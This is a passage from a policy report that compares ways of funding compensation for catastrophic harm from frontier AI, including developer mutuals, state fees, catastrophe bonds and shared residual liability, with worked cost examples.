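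Losses may not track revenue this closely. A developer could double its income by selling coding assistants without making an engineered pandemic any worse, and a new model could help someone build a weapon before it brought in much revenue. A large balance is reassuring only if it is large relative to the harm it might have to cover, so a fund's managers would need to re-estimate that harm every year.

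### A mutual that developers would own

An insurer promises to pay up to a stated limit from the first day of a policy. Developers who jointly owned an insurer could therefore be covered before they had saved the full amount, provided the insurer started with enough capital. Trout (2025) and the later report by Trout and colleagues both propose such a mutual for frontier developers. Members would pay premiums, and the mutual would pay for catastrophic harm that any of them caused. As a non-profit, it would return any surplus to them.

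Trout doubts that developers would form one unprompted, because each is competing for customers and has reasons to put off the expense. He therefore recommends that the government require insurance, but only from the few developers at the frontier and only for specified catastrophes. Each developer would need cover of about $2 billion or more. The policies would have to include dangers that insurers usually exclude, such as the failure of critical infrastructure or harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

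Trout contrasts this with requiring many AI companies to carry about $100 million of cover against all kinds of harm. Several insurers would probably offer such policies, but they would divide their attention among many customers and learn mainly by waiting for claims. They would almost certainly exclude catastrophes if the law allowed it. Developers could then satisfy the law without insuring the losses that justify a fund.

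He would also stop a developer from meeting the requirement through a captive that insures only its parent. Otherwise the richest developers would insure themselves, and the others would have to find cover without those developers' premiums. The ban would not affect the proposed mutual, which Trout and colleagues call a "group captive", because it pools the money of several companies.

Insurers told Trout that a few of them might cover several hundred million dollars for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit. He expects that developers would struggle to find coverage above $500 million. If a $2 billion policy were available at those rates, it would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. Five developers each buying one would together pay $600 million to $1 billion, about a third to a half of what they pay in the running example.

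If it paid no claims or expenses and earned 4 percent interest, the mutual would take two to four years to collect enough for one $2 billion loss. Trout expects a mutual to charge less than ordinary insurers, so this would take longer. To cover such a loss before then, the members would have to contribute capital at the start, or the mutual would have to buy reinsurance. Trout and colleagues want reinsurers involved for their expertise but don't expect them to supply most of the money.

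If the developers failed to cooperate, Trout would have the government force insurers to cover them through a joint underwriting association, a body in which many insurers share a risk that none wants. The developers would pay more and have no claim on any surplus. He considers this second best and hopes the prospect would persuade the developers to form the mutual.

### What the nuclear mutual has saved

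The model for the AI mutual is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the insurer that American nuclear operators own. At the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, cover for damage to a plant was $200 million, according to Marsh's *5 lessons from the Three Mile Island nuclear accident*. The cleanup eventually cost almost five times that much. Many operators also had no insurance for income lost while a plant was shut. The industry formed NEIL in 1980 to provide more of both kinds of cover.

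NEIL now insures essentially all the property of American nuclear utilities, according to a June 2026 assessment by AM Best, an insurance rating agency. NEIL aims to hold enough money to pay two losses at the full policy limit. An undated Weiss Ratings listing, *Nuclear Electric Ins Ltd*, puts NEIL's total assets at $5.32 billion and its capital at $4.00 billion.

NEIL distributes money to its members in good years, and after a large loss it could stop those payments and keep the cash. It can also charge each member up to ten times its annual premium, though it has never done so. Members must have an investment-grade credit rating or put up collateral, so that they can pay such a charge. A developers' mutual could likewise build up its fund to a target and then return the excess, but it would need to raise the target as the possible losses grew.

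To meet NEIL's standard of holding enough to pay two full losses, an AI mutual with policy limits of $2 billion would need $4 billion. Collecting that would take between four and seven years at premiums of $600 million to $1 billion a year. The standard might be too low for a mutual that covers five developers. If attackers used the same technique against all five developers' models in one week, the mutual could owe $10 billion.

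The comparison with NEIL is also weak because an engineer can estimate the cost of repairing or replacing a plant that NEIL insures, whereas an AI mutual would pay strangers for harm with no known limit. NEIL does support liability insurance indirectly. ANI, the pool that insures reactor operators against public claims, says NEIL provides it with a significant amount of reinsurance. ELINI covers liability directly, and its *Annual Report 2025* lists EDF, Ontario Power Generation and many other nuclear companies among its members. But its premiums were only €14.0 million in 2023, far less than developers would have to pay. Competing and neighbouring nuclear companies have run insurers together for decades, but their record does not show that a handful of companies can insure one another against $2 billion claims from the public.

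### Fees that the state would spend

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government insure developers against disasters too large for any private insurer. Under his AI Disaster Insurance Program, every developer would have to pay a fee for each large training run, the process in which a model learns from data. In return, the state would pay the damages the developer owed after a disaster.

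The fee would depend on a run's "effective compute", the number of calculations it used multiplied by a government agency's estimate of how efficient its algorithms were. If a new algorithm achieved the same result with half the calculations, each calculation would count double, so the developer would pay the same fee for an equally capable model. The fee would also depend on how likely experts thought a disaster was, according to a regular survey, and the scale would stay fixed between surveys.

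Trout's proposal would charge developers for training rather than sales, so the state would receive money before a model had earned any. But a developer would pay only once for a model that customers might use for years. A developer that stopped training large models would stop paying, even though its older models could still cause harm.

Trout recommends that the government use the fees to help pay for safety research. Developers would choose projects to support, and the government would add more money to those with many supporters. The formula, known as quadratic financing, sets a project's total funding by taking the square root of each contribution, adding the roots and squaring the result. A project that received $4 million from one developer would get no public money, while a project that received $1 million from each of four developers would get another $12 million from the government,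 for a total of $16 million. More public money would therefore go to research that would benefit the whole industry but that no single company wants to pay for alone.

If the five developers in the running example paid $2 billion a year in fees and the state spent it all on research, the fund would hold nothing for victims after three years instead of $6.24 billion. The state would still owe the damages after a disaster and would have to tax or borrow to pay them, so despite the programme's name, victims would be relying on a government promise without a reserve.

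The research might still be the better use of the money. Spending $6 billion on it would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a $100 billion disaster by at least six percentage points. Nobody knows whether it would, but the case for prevention gets stronger as the possible loss increases. Trout notes that an existential disaster would leave the government judgment-proof too, and a reserve would then be useless. But for a loss of $4 billion or $10 billion, a reserve could pay most or all of the victims.

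A scheme can build a reserve and also pay the state for a guarantee. Pool Re, which reinsures terrorism risk in Britain, has built a fund of more than £7 billion with its member insurers and pays the Treasury a yearly premium for an unlimited guarantee, according to its *Annual Report* (2025).

### Catastrophe bonds

Developers could also have a large sum ready at once through catastrophe bonds, which insurers use mainly for hurricanes and earthquakes. Reti and Weil set out a version for AI in AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026). A developer would create a separate company to sell the bonds and keep the investors' money in safe assets as collateral. The developer would pay the investors a yearly return, called the coupon. If a specified disaster happened before the bond matured, the investors would lose some or all of the collateral, which would go towards the damages.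 Otherwise they would get their money back at maturity, which for catastrophe bonds is commonly about three years after the sale.

The bond's terms must define the disaster, or trigger, in advance. Reti and Weil describe three options:

- A court award is an accurate trigger, but victims and investors might wait years for it.
- A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised control of a set amount of resources, would release money sooner. The difficulty is choosing an event that reliably indicates a catastrophe.
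- A threshold for the whole industry's AI losses would avoid arguments about which developer was responsible, but it would weaken each developer's reason to be careful.

They suggest that early bonds might combine the first two. A measurable event would move the collateral into escrow, and the victims would receive it once a court confirmed who was liable. This would protect the money during the case but would not speed up the court's decision.

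Investors would want a high return because nobody knows how likely a payout is. Reti and Weil assume that investors should expect to lose 2 percent of their money a year on average. They add four to six times that amount as a reward for bearing an unfamiliar risk:

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% a year

By one estimate, five large developers might each pay about $10 million a year at first. The total of $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of collateral. By the same estimate, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years if governments required the bonds or investors gained confidence.

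A bond provides money sooner than saving does. If the five developers saved the same $50 million a year at 4 percent interest, they would have $156 million after three years. They would need seven years to reach $350 million and nine to reach $500 million. But after nine years without a disaster, they would have about $529 million, while developers who had spent $450 million on bonds would have nothing left from it. A fund could therefore use bonds in its early years and buy fewer as its own balance grew.

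Trout and colleagues doubt that bonds could provide much of the cover. Investors must put up the full amount in advance, whereas a reinsurer can use the same capital to back many promises that are unlikely to fall due together. That makes bonds expensive, and they supply only about 0.5 percent of cyber insurance cover. The initial $500 million that Reti and Weil envisage would pay for only 0.5 percent of a $100 billion loss.

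The two groups also disagree about what could be learned from a bond's price. Reti and Weil argue that trading would pool what investors know about AI risk, and that if bonds failed to sell at plausible prices, the danger might be greater than developers had assumed. Trout and colleagues reply that investors know far less than developers and would need expensive technical assessments before they could price the risk. Weak demand might then mean only that investors did not understand the product. Reti and Weil would require developers to publish safety information and submit to outside audits, which would narrow this gap in knowledge. But much of the useful information would then come from the audits rather than the market.

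One of the main attractions of a hurricane bond is that hurricanes have little effect on the stock market. A serious AI disaster, however, would probably cause AI shares to fall, so many investors would lose money on an AI bond and on their shares at the same time. Reti and Weil suggest that buyers could protect themselves by betting against technology stocks, though the cost of those bets would reduce the return that made the bond attractive.

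Even without a disaster, developers would have to sell new bonds each time the old ones matured, at whatever price investors then demanded. A payout would use up the collateral, and developers would have to find new investors while the losses were still recent.

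## How would developers be charged after a loss?

Savings and bonds tie up money for years in case a disaster happens. Developers could instead keep their money and promise to pay if a rival causes more harm than it can afford. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), Ben Gil Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes making the other frontier developers pay the "residual", meaning any damages the responsible developer cannot pay.

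### From the verdict to the bill

In the running example, developer B has yearly AI revenue of $60 billion. Suppose its model causes $32 billion in damage, and B and its insurers can pay only $20 billion. Friedman's scheme would then work in this order:

1. Victims sue B, and a court finds it liable for $32 billion.
2. B pays $20 billion and becomes insolvent.
3. The other four developers become liable for the remaining $12 billion.
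4. A formula divides that sum according to how risky each of the four is, using figures such as computing power and AI revenue.
5. The four developers pay, and the money goes to B's victims.

Ordinary insurance would pay first. Friedman points out in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* that this would simply raise the point at which the other developers start to pay. If B had bought another $5 billion of cover, the others would owe $7 billion.

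Friedman would have the other developers cover the whole excess, however large. If B had caused $100 billion in damage, its four rivals would owe $80 billion, more than half of their combined yearly revenue of $140 billion. The law caps what reactor owners can be charged. A similar cap would protect AI developers from ruin but leave some victims unpaid.

### When should the others start to pay?

Friedman considers four triggers. The table applies them to B's $32 billion loss, with invented thresholds.

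| Trigger | B pays | The other four pay |
|---|---|---|
| B becomes insolvent | $20 billion | $12 billion |
| Damages pass a fixed sum of $10 billion | $10 billion | $22 billion |
| B has paid 75 percent of what it can afford | $15 billion | $17 billion |
| An official decides | Up to $20 billion | The rest |

Making B pay until it is insolvent gives it the strongest reason to be careful, because it loses everything before its rivals pay anything. A fixed sum is easier to predict, but it doesn't adjust for a developer's size. The smallest developer, E, would probably fail long before paying $10 billion, so the law would still need insolvency as a fallback. A percentage adjusts for size, but someone would have to value the company during a crisis. An official could weigh all of this, but every developer in trouble would lobby that official.

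Friedman still sees reasons to keep the developer responsible for a loss in business in some cases. It might be close to a safety breakthrough, or be the company best able to prevent further harm. If it collapsed, less careful companies or foreign competitors could acquire its staff and technology. He suggests that insolvency could remain the normal trigger, with exceptions for such cases.

A surviving developer could also repay its rivals, and Friedman would allow the law to treat the rivals' payments as loans. Under the fixed trigger, B would owe its rivals $22 billion. Repaying 5 percent of its revenue, or $3 billion a year, would take more than seven years even without interest, and almost fifteen if the disaster halved its revenue.

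Exceptions could easily become the norm, since any developer can claim to be close to a breakthrough. An insolvent developer also need not close. A bankruptcy court could cancel the existing shares in B, hand the company to its creditors and keep the safety staff at work. That would preserve most of what Friedman wants to save without sparing the owners.

### The insurance associations behind the idea

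Friedman modelled his scheme on state guaranty associations, which pay claims when an American insurer fails. States require their licensed insurers to join. Most associations hold little money and bill the surviving members after an insurer fails.

State laws differ, but the NAIC's *Property and Casualty Insurance Guaranty Association Model Act* (2009), a template for state laws from the state regulators' national body, shows the usual design. Once a court orders a failed insurer's liquidation, the state's guaranty association pays workers' compensation claims in full and most other claims up to $500,000 per claimant. It charges the other insurers in proportion to the premiums they collected in the state the year before.

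No insurer has to pay more than 2 percent of those premiums in a year. In a state where the surviving insurers collect $10 billion, the association can therefore raise $200 million a year, and a $700 million failure takes four years to pay off. Until then, the association divides the money it has among the claims and pays the rest as more arrives, and it may also borrow.

Under the same limit, the four AI developers would pay at most $2.8 billion a year. At that rate, they could cover the $12 billion in five years, but would need almost 29 years to cover an $80 billion excess.

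Some states have different rules. Wyoming and Michigan cap charges at 1 percent, New York sets no limit, and Florida can charge another 4 percent in an emergency, according to the *2025 Summary of Property and Casualty Insurance Guaranty Fund Statutes* (2025) from NCIGF, the associations' national organisation.

In many states, insurers can recover the cost of an assessment from customers through higher premiums or a surcharge, and the NCIGF summary lists 21 states that offer a tax credit. In Alabama, an insurer can subtract 20 percent of an assessment from its premium tax in each of the following five years, according to the NAIC's *Property and Casualty Guaranty Association Laws* (2024). An insurer that pays $10 million can get all of it back if it owes enough tax. At 5 percent interest, those credits are worth about $8.7 million on the day it pays, so the state bears about 87 percent of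 the cost.

Copying this credit would defeat much of Friedman's purpose. If the other four developers could pass 87 percent of their bill to taxpayers, they would have little reason to care how B behaved. A law for AI could leave it out, although developers might still pass costs on to customers by raising their prices.

### What is a $12 billion promise worth?

Suppose the law lets the four developers pay their $12 billion in five equal instalments, at the end of each year. Each instalment is $2.4 billion, or 1.7 percent of their combined revenue. Money that arrives later is worth less, because its recipients cannot use or invest it in the meantime. At 5 percent interest, the promise is worth this much on the day of the loss:

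$2.4 billion ÷ 1.05 + $2.4 billion ÷ 1.05² + … + $2.4 billion ÷ 1.05⁵ = about $10.4 billion

The fund could borrow about that much against the instalments and pay victims immediately. Victims would receive 87 cents for each dollar they were owed, unless the law made developers pay interest as well. Lenders would offer less if they doubted that the developers would pay, and they would have good reason to doubt it after an AI catastrophe.

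Trout and colleagues describe how such a disaster could spread. Businesses might refuse to buy AI systems, investors might sell AI shares, lenders might tighten credit, and regulators might impose new restrictions. The four developers would then have less income and more trouble borrowing just as the first bill arrived. The table shows how this could affect the promise if the developers split the bill in proportion to revenue.

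| After the loss | The fund collects | Value on the day of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| All four pay on time | $12.0 billion over 5 years | $10.4 billion |
| All four pay on time, but lenders demand 15% interest | $12.0 billion over 5 years | $8.0 billion |
| Revenue halves, and the law limits payments to 2% of it | $12.0 billion over 9 years | $9.6 billion |
| Revenue halves, the 2% limit applies and lenders demand 15% | $12.0 billion over 9 years | $6.5 billion |
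| A, the largest developer, fails after two instalments | $7.9 billion over 5 years | $7.0 billion |
| A fails before paying anything | $5.1 billion over 5 years | $4.5 billion |

The worst cases involve A failing, because it owes $6.9 billion of the $12 billion. The law could require the remaining three developers to cover A's share, but that would raise their payments from 1.7 to 4 percent of revenue. If their revenue had also halved, they would owe 8 percent, and another might fail.

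If the public blamed a disaster on B's carelessness rather than on AI in general, B's customers might move to its rivals. If half of B's revenue went to the other four developers, their combined revenue would rise from $140 billion to $170 billion, and the $2.4 billion instalment would be easier to pay. The promise is therefore most reliable when only one company's reputation suffers. Trout and colleagues, however, think a severe accident would damage every frontier developer. They present shared liability as a formal version of a reputation the companies already share, but that shared reputation also makes the promise risky, because all the companies could lose revenue at once.

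Insurance associations can excuse or postpone a weak member's payment if it would push the member's capital below the legal minimum. Stronger members pay more for a while and later receive a refund or credit. The weak insurer cannot pay dividends in the meantime, but that restriction would matter little to a young AI developer that pays none. More importantly, postponement works only if some members remain strong enough to pay the extra amount.

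An optional part of the NAIC template warns that an earthquake, storm or fire could make many insurers insolvent at once. California, Tennessee and Virginia have special borrowing provisions for catastrophes or disasters, and Texas may authorise additional assessments. The associations can expect to repay the debt from future premiums because people still buy insurance after an earthquake, but an AI fund could be less sure of its members' future revenue.

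### Making the promise safer

Reactor owners must show every year that they could pay their after-loss charge. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule, *§ 140.21 Licensee guarantees of payment of deferred premiums*, lets them choose among several kinds of proof. An owner can, for example, obtain a letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay if the owner does not), place government securities in escrow, or submit a certified financial statement showing that it has enough cash or could generate it within three months.

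Some reactor owners are limited liability companies, whose creditors cannot claim their parent companies' assets. *Nuclear Regulation*, a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined whether such owners could pay. It found that the reactor insurers' pool asks them for a letter of guarantee from a parent or affiliate with sufficient assets. Asking AI developers for the same guarantee would help with Google DeepMind, whose parent has other sources of income, but not with a company that has no wealthy parent.

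If a reactor owner still fails to pay, the commission pays on the owner's behalf and then claims the money back, under the regulation in FindLaw's *Commission guarantee and reimbursement agreements*. Rating agencies generally consider reactor owners' ability to meet their obligations adequate or strong, according to a later GAO review. A government that gave AI developers the same guarantee would take on more risk, because their finances are much less settled.

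Developers could secure their own promises instead, but any of the five might cause the loss, so each would have to secure the largest share it could owe. If they divided the bill by revenue, A's largest share would be $6.9 billion, owed if B failed, and B's would be $6.0 billion, owed if A failed. C would have to secure $4.0 billion, D $1.5 billion and E $0.5 billion. Together they would have to secure $18.9 billion, even though the fund would collect only $12 billion after any one disaster.

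The costs below assume that banks charge 1 percent a year for a letter of credit, and that government bonds earn 4 percent while a developer could earn 10 percent by investing the same money in its own business.

| Security | Amount | Cost per year before any loss |
|---|---|---|
| Letters of credit | $18.9 billion | $189 million |
| Government bonds held as collateral | $18.9 billion | $1.13 billion |
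| Standing reserve equal to one instalment | $2.4 billion | $144 million |

Collateral is the safest choice as long as it consists of government bonds rather than AI shares, which would lose value in the same disaster. But it is so expensive that developers might as well save in advance. Letters of credit cost much less, but banks usually issue them for a limited period and might refuse to renew them after a scare. The fund would need the right to draw the full amount if a bank refused.

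A small reserve would let the fund pay its first $2.4 billion immediately instead of waiting a year. A few insurance associations already keep one. New York's fund charges its members when its balance falls below $150 million, and Pennsylvania's workers' compensation fund does the same below $500 million. As early as the nineteenth century, Ohio and Iowa made banks guarantee one another and also kept an insurance fund that could reimburse banks after a special assessment, according to the FDIC (2024), the federal agency that insures bank deposits.

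The cheapest sensible arrangement for AI is probably a reserve for the first instalment and letters of credit for the other four. It would cost about $295 million a year, or 0.15 percent of the five developers' revenue. If banks charged 3 percent because they considered AI developers risky, the cost would roughly double to $600 million. Both figures are well below the $2 billion a year that the developers would pay into the savings fund described earlier, but they would first have to put $2.4 billion into the reserve.

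### Would developers become careless, or collude?

Friedman argues that the insolvency trigger largely contains the moral hazard of shared payment, because B would lose its $20 billion first. His scheme would move the cost of any further damage from the victims to companies that can help prevent it. Those companies would have more reason to put pressure on B if they suspected it had become reckless.

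If the trigger were lower, B would keep some of its money and the worry would be more serious. Friedman suggests charging riskier developers a larger share when a rival fails, making B repay what others spend on its behalf, and restricting B's access to government grants and legal safe harbours. Repayment is probably the most useful because it falls directly on the company that caused the harm.

Friedman's scheme could also give developers a reason to help one another become safer. They now have little reason to share alignment tools, which are methods for keeping an AI system's behaviour in line with its developers' intentions, because rivals can copy them without paying. Under the scheme, A would owe $6.9 billion if B failed. If giving B a safety tool cut the yearly chance of that bill by one percentage point, A would save about $69 million a year on average.

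American banking offers some evidence that mutual liability can work. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says that before the Civil War, bank insurance schemes in Indiana, Ohio and Iowa did much better than those in New York, Vermont and Michigan. It attributes the difference to the successful schemes making member banks liable without limit for one another's debts. However, official examiners also supervised Indiana's banks, so pressure from other members may not fully explain the results.

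Rivals who meet to discuss safety might also agree to raise prices, delay products or keep newcomers out. Friedman thinks genuine safety cooperation would survive the "rule of reason", under which American courts weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. He would accept an antitrust exemption in the law to remove any doubt. He adds that many large American law firms insure one another through mutuals while competing for clients.

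The exemption would have to be narrow, because sharing test results and requiring outside audits would reduce the chance of a disaster, but agreeing on prices would not. Agreements on release dates are harder to judge. Jointly delaying a dangerous model could save lives, but established developers could use the same power against a newcomer. A regulator could approve such agreements one at a time, but Friedman wants companies to handle more of the work partly because regulators are slow.

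### Waiting for a court

Under Friedman's scheme, no developer owes anything until a court has found the responsible developer liable. He acknowledges that if courts rarely find developers liable, the other developers will have little to fear. He leaves the choice of liability rule open and says the scheme could work with any rule.

The Future of Life Institute and Trout both propose strict liability, under which victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless. Victims would still have to prove that the developer's model caused their losses. Trout would let a developer argue that the victims caused the harm themselves or failed to limit it.

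Proof may be hard to obtain, because investigators may need records of what users asked, what the model did and how another company had modified it. Trout and colleagues warn that companies sometimes bury technical findings that could show negligence. Friedman's scheme could make proof even harder to get. B's rivals would owe $12 billion if B lost in court, so the experts best able to explain the failure might work for companies that wanted the victims to lose.

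Bankruptcy creates the opposite danger. Once B expects to lose everything, it has little reason to fight a $32 billion claim, or even a $50 billion one, because its rivals will pay the difference. To guard against this, the NAIC template lets guaranty associations contest a settlement the insurer agreed to in the 120 days before liquidation if the insurer did not take reasonable care. They can also ask a court to reopen a judgment in a case the insurer failed to defend. An AI fund would need similar rights, even though victims might then have to win their case twice.

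If the case took three years and the instalments began only afterwards, the delay would also reduce the promise's value on the day of the loss from $10.4 billion to $9.0 billion. An interim payment from the reserve could help people with urgent needs, but the fund might not get the money back if B later won.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that liability for damages is an inadequate way to govern frontier AI and has some perverse effects. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to investigate and reduce risks before anyone is hurt. Friedman stresses that his scheme could operate alongside such regulation and does not claim that it could replace it. Ramakrishnan's criticism therefore applies most strongly to proposals to use shared liability instead of safety rules.

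### Developers who are abroad, give models away or leave

A country could require AI developers to join a fund before selling there, much as states do with insurers. But a foreign developer with few local assets could refuse to pay its bill after a disaster and leave the market. If C did this, the other three would pay 2.4 percent of their revenue each year instead of 1.7 percent. The country could prevent this by requiring foreign members to post collateral with a local bank before their first sale.

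That would not reach a foreign developer that sells nothing and publishes its model's weights online. Even if the developer joined, a charge based on revenue would raise little from it. Friedman's formula also counts computing power and model size, which would increase the developer's bill without giving it more money to pay.

Members might also leave if they expected a large bill. Vermont set up a bank insurance fund in 1831 and let members quit at any time. By 1859 none remained. The fund could cover only 72 percent of its obligations, according to the Cato Institute, and taxpayers had to pay the rest.

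Under the NAIC template, an insurer that gives up its licence remains liable for assessments related to any insurer that failed before it left, even if the association bills it later. With this rule, if B caused its disaster in the fourth year and A left in the fifth, A would still owe its full $6.9 billion. If A had left in the third year, it would owe nothing.

This gap matters more for AI than for insurance, because developers might recognise a danger before it caused any loss. Suppose tests showed in the third year that B's latest model could help people make a biological weapon. A could leave the fund at once and avoid paying for any disaster that followed. To prevent this, the law could keep members liable for new disasters for, say, three years after they leave, and base their shares on their revenue in their last full year of membership. Their letters of credit or collateral would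 have to stay in place for the same period.

Such a rule would make A pay for conduct it could no longer influence, and anyone who bought the company would take on the risk. A's share could therefore fall by a third each year. Membership would also have to be compulsory, since few developers would volunteer to join a fund that could still charge them after they left.

If a departing developer had published its models' weights, people could go on using them long after the company had closed. The law could require the remaining members to cover harm from any model released while its developer belonged to the fund. Victims would then have someone to collect from, but the remaining members would be responsible for models that neither they nor the original developer could withdraw.

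## How would each developer's share be set, and would it change behaviour?

The examples so far have mostly divided the bill by revenue, which collects the most from the developers best able to pay but is a poor measure of danger. A company that sells writing assistants to millions of people may be less likely to cause a catastrophe than a small one whose model designs proteins. Friedman's formula therefore combines AI revenue with computing power and parameter count (the number of adjustable values in a model). He borrows the approach from the FDIC, which combines several financial and risk measures to set what each bank pays for deposit insurance.

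### What each basis measures

Developers could reduce most of these charges without becoming any safer.

| Basis | What it tracks | How a developer could avoid it | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Membership of the fund | Merge with another member | Badly, if some members grow much faster than others |
| Revenue | Ability to pay and, roughly, how much customers use its models | Book AI sales under other products | Well, because it grows with the industry |
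| Training compute | How capable its models are | Build on another company's model | Badly, unless someone adjusts for better algorithms |
| Parameter count | How large its models are | Train a small model to imitate a large one | Badly, because small models keep improving |
| Deployment | How many people and businesses one fault could affect | Keep its strongest models for its own use | Fairly well, though the meaning of "use" changes as AI systems take on longer tasks |
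| Audited safety measures | How careful it is | Prepare for the audit rather than the danger | Quickly, so auditors must keep updating their tests |

Parameter count is probably the weakest basis. Friedman warns that a rule requiring audits only above a fixed number of parameters could soon miss dangerous models, because new designs may need fewer parameters. His own formula would have the same flaw if it gave parameter count much weight.

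Trout's "effective compute" adjusts for better algorithms, but developers keep many of their techniques secret, so a government agency might struggle to estimate the adjustment. The measure also leaves out the computing a model uses after training. A developer could train a modest model, run it for longer on each problem, and pay a smaller fee for similar results.

How widely a developer's models are deployed is the best guide to the correlated losses they could cause. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers work with developers to track how much AI each customer uses, and a fund could get the same figures from its members. But deployment is a poor guide to the danger of an engineered pandemic, because a terrorist needs only one copy of a model.

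### Dividing the $12 billion

In the running example, developer B has failed and the other four owe $12 billion. The table shows each developer's bill under four formulas, with the percentage of its yearly revenue in brackets.

| Developer | Equal shares | Revenue | Training compute | Revenue × risk weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3.0 billion (3.8%) | $6.9 billion (8.6%) | $6.0 billion (7.5%) | $7.1 billion (8.9%) |
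| C | $3.0 billion (7.5%) | $3.4 billion (8.6%) | $2.4 billion (6.0%) | $1.8 billion (4.4%) |
| D | $3.0 billion (20%) | $1.3 billion (8.6%) | $2.4 billion (16%) | $2.7 billion (17.8%) |
| E | $3.0 billion (60%) | $0.4 billion (8.6%) | $1.2 billion (24%) | $0.4 billion (8.9%) |

Equal shares would save A $3.9 billion relative to a revenue formula but would probably ruin E. If E then failed to pay, the fund would lose a quarter of its money, compared with less than 4 percent under the revenue formula.

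The compute column assumes that A did half of the four developers' training, C and D a fifth each, and E a tenth. Charging by compute is hard on young companies, which often train large models before they have many customers. That may be fair if the models are dangerous, but it also protects A from competition.

For the last column, auditors have given each developer a risk weight. C has strong safeguards and gets 0.5, D has weak ones and gets 2, and A and E get 1. The fund multiplies each developer's revenue by its weight and divides the bill in proportion to the results. D's share is therefore:

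($15 billion × 2) ÷ $135 billion × $12 billion = $2.7 billion

The weighting saves C $1.65 billion. D pays most of the difference, but A also pays about $250 million more than under the revenue formula, even though its auditors found nothing unusual. The total is fixed, so when one developer earns a discount, the others must pay more. Each developer would therefore have a reason to argue that its rivals' audits were too generous.

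### Charges that do not reward care

A developer cannot reduce a revenue charge by being careful. The charge may discourage some sales by making them more expensive for the developer, but each sale remains as risky as before. Trout describes this as an effect on activity rather than care. He still thinks it could be useful, because competition may be pushing developers to release products faster and more widely than is good for society.

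A crude fee formula does little to reward care, as the early nuclear scheme shows. When the federal government indemnified reactor operators, it charged each plant a fee equal to its maximum power output multiplied by a fixed rate. As Trout points out, an operator could lower the fee only by designing a smaller reactor. Better training, maintenance and emergency planning did not reduce it. American Nuclear Insurers, by contrast, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and uses the results to adjust each plant's premium.

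The timing of payments also affects how strongly a risk weight rewards better safeguards. If D improved its safeguards and its weight fell from 2 to 1, its share of a $12 billion after-loss assessment would fall by about $1.2 billion, but D would save that money only if a rival caused a disaster. If the chance of such an assessment were 1 percent a year, D's expected saving would be about $12 million a year. If the five developers instead paid $2 billion a year in advance contributions, with the same weights as before and a weight of 1 for B, D would save $141 million every year. An after-loss assessment would match that incentive only if its yearly chance were about 12 percent.

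### Asking experts how likely a disaster is

Any risk weight needs an estimate of risk, and the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that would pay. Under Trout's AI Disaster Insurance Program, a government agency would survey experts, including the developers, perhaps once a year. Trout's example of a survey question is how likely a model trained with a certain amount of compute is to cause a particular disaster within a set time.

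The agency could not check the answers by waiting for disasters, so Trout would score them with the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than the experts predicted.

Suppose the agency asks 100 experts whether a planned training run has more than a 1 percent chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. Forty say yes, and they predict on average that 30 percent of the group will agree with them. The other 60 say no and predict that only 15 percent will say yes. The method combines all the predictions with a geometric mean, which comes to about 20 percent for yes and 79 percent for no. It then scores each answer by comparing its actual frequency with its predicted frequency:

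Yes: log₂(40 ÷ 20) = 1.0

No: log₂(60 ÷ 79) = −0.4

If the agency pays each expert $10,000 plus $10,000 a point, those who said yes receive about $20,000 and those who said no about $6,000. Those who said yes receive more because, although fewer people said yes than no, twice as many said yes as the group had predicted. These figures exclude a second part of the score, which rewards experts for accurately predicting the others' answers.

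The method encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who believes the risk is high expects more people to say yes than the average prediction implies, so she expects yes to score well. If she expects 30 percent to say yes and knows what each side will predict, she expects about $17,000 for an honest yes and $8,000 for a false no. An expert who believes the risk is low expects about $10,400 for an honest no and $8,500 for a false yes. The method works only if each expert believes most of the others are also honest.

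These payments would be too small to outweigh what a developer could save by lying. Suppose its fee for a training run equals $100 billion multiplied by the experts' average estimate of the chance of disaster. If the developer is one of 100 respondents and answers zero when it believes the chance is 1 percent, the average falls by 0.01 percentage points and the developer saves $10 million. An honest answer would earn it only about $9,000 more.

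Trout suggests two ways round this. The agency could increase the reward for honesty, but in this example it would have to multiply the payments by more than a thousand. A survey that cost $1.2 million would then cost about $1.3 billion, unless the agency paid the higher rate only to developers. Or it could leave out D's answer when it calculated D's own fee. D would then gain nothing by understating the risk, and an honest answer would raise its rivals' fees. But D could raise their fees even more by exaggerating the risk, so the agency would have to guard against that instead.

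He would also make most of the respondents independent experts, fine developers heavily for collusion and reward whistleblowers. He would ban private surveys of the experts just before the official one, since respondents might copy the results instead of using their own knowledge. A developer that skipped the latest survey could not train a new frontier model until it took part in another. In return, developers could report how dangerous they thought a model was without revealing the technical secrets behind that judgment.

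There is little evidence that the method would work for this purpose. Trout says the available studies agree with the theory but that the theory needs more testing, and the only experimental work he cites for it appeared in a marketing journal in 2013. Even a perfect survey would show only what experts believe, and they could all be wrong. A survey that asked only about compute would also repeat the mistake of the nuclear fee, because two developers planning runs of the same size would pay the same, however different their safeguards. The agency would have to ask about each developer separately, or about particular safeguards, to give developers a financial reason to be more careful.

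### What happened when Michigan priced fuel tanks by risk

The best real-world evidence on risk-based charges comes from filling stations. Federal rules in 1988 required owners of underground fuel tanks to have at least $1 million of cover for each leak, either from an insurer or through a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana soon set up funds that paid for cleaning up leaks and compensating neighbours. Drivers supplied most of the money through a fuel tax. Owners typically paid about $100 a year for each tank, whether it was new fibreglass or thirty-year-old bare steel.

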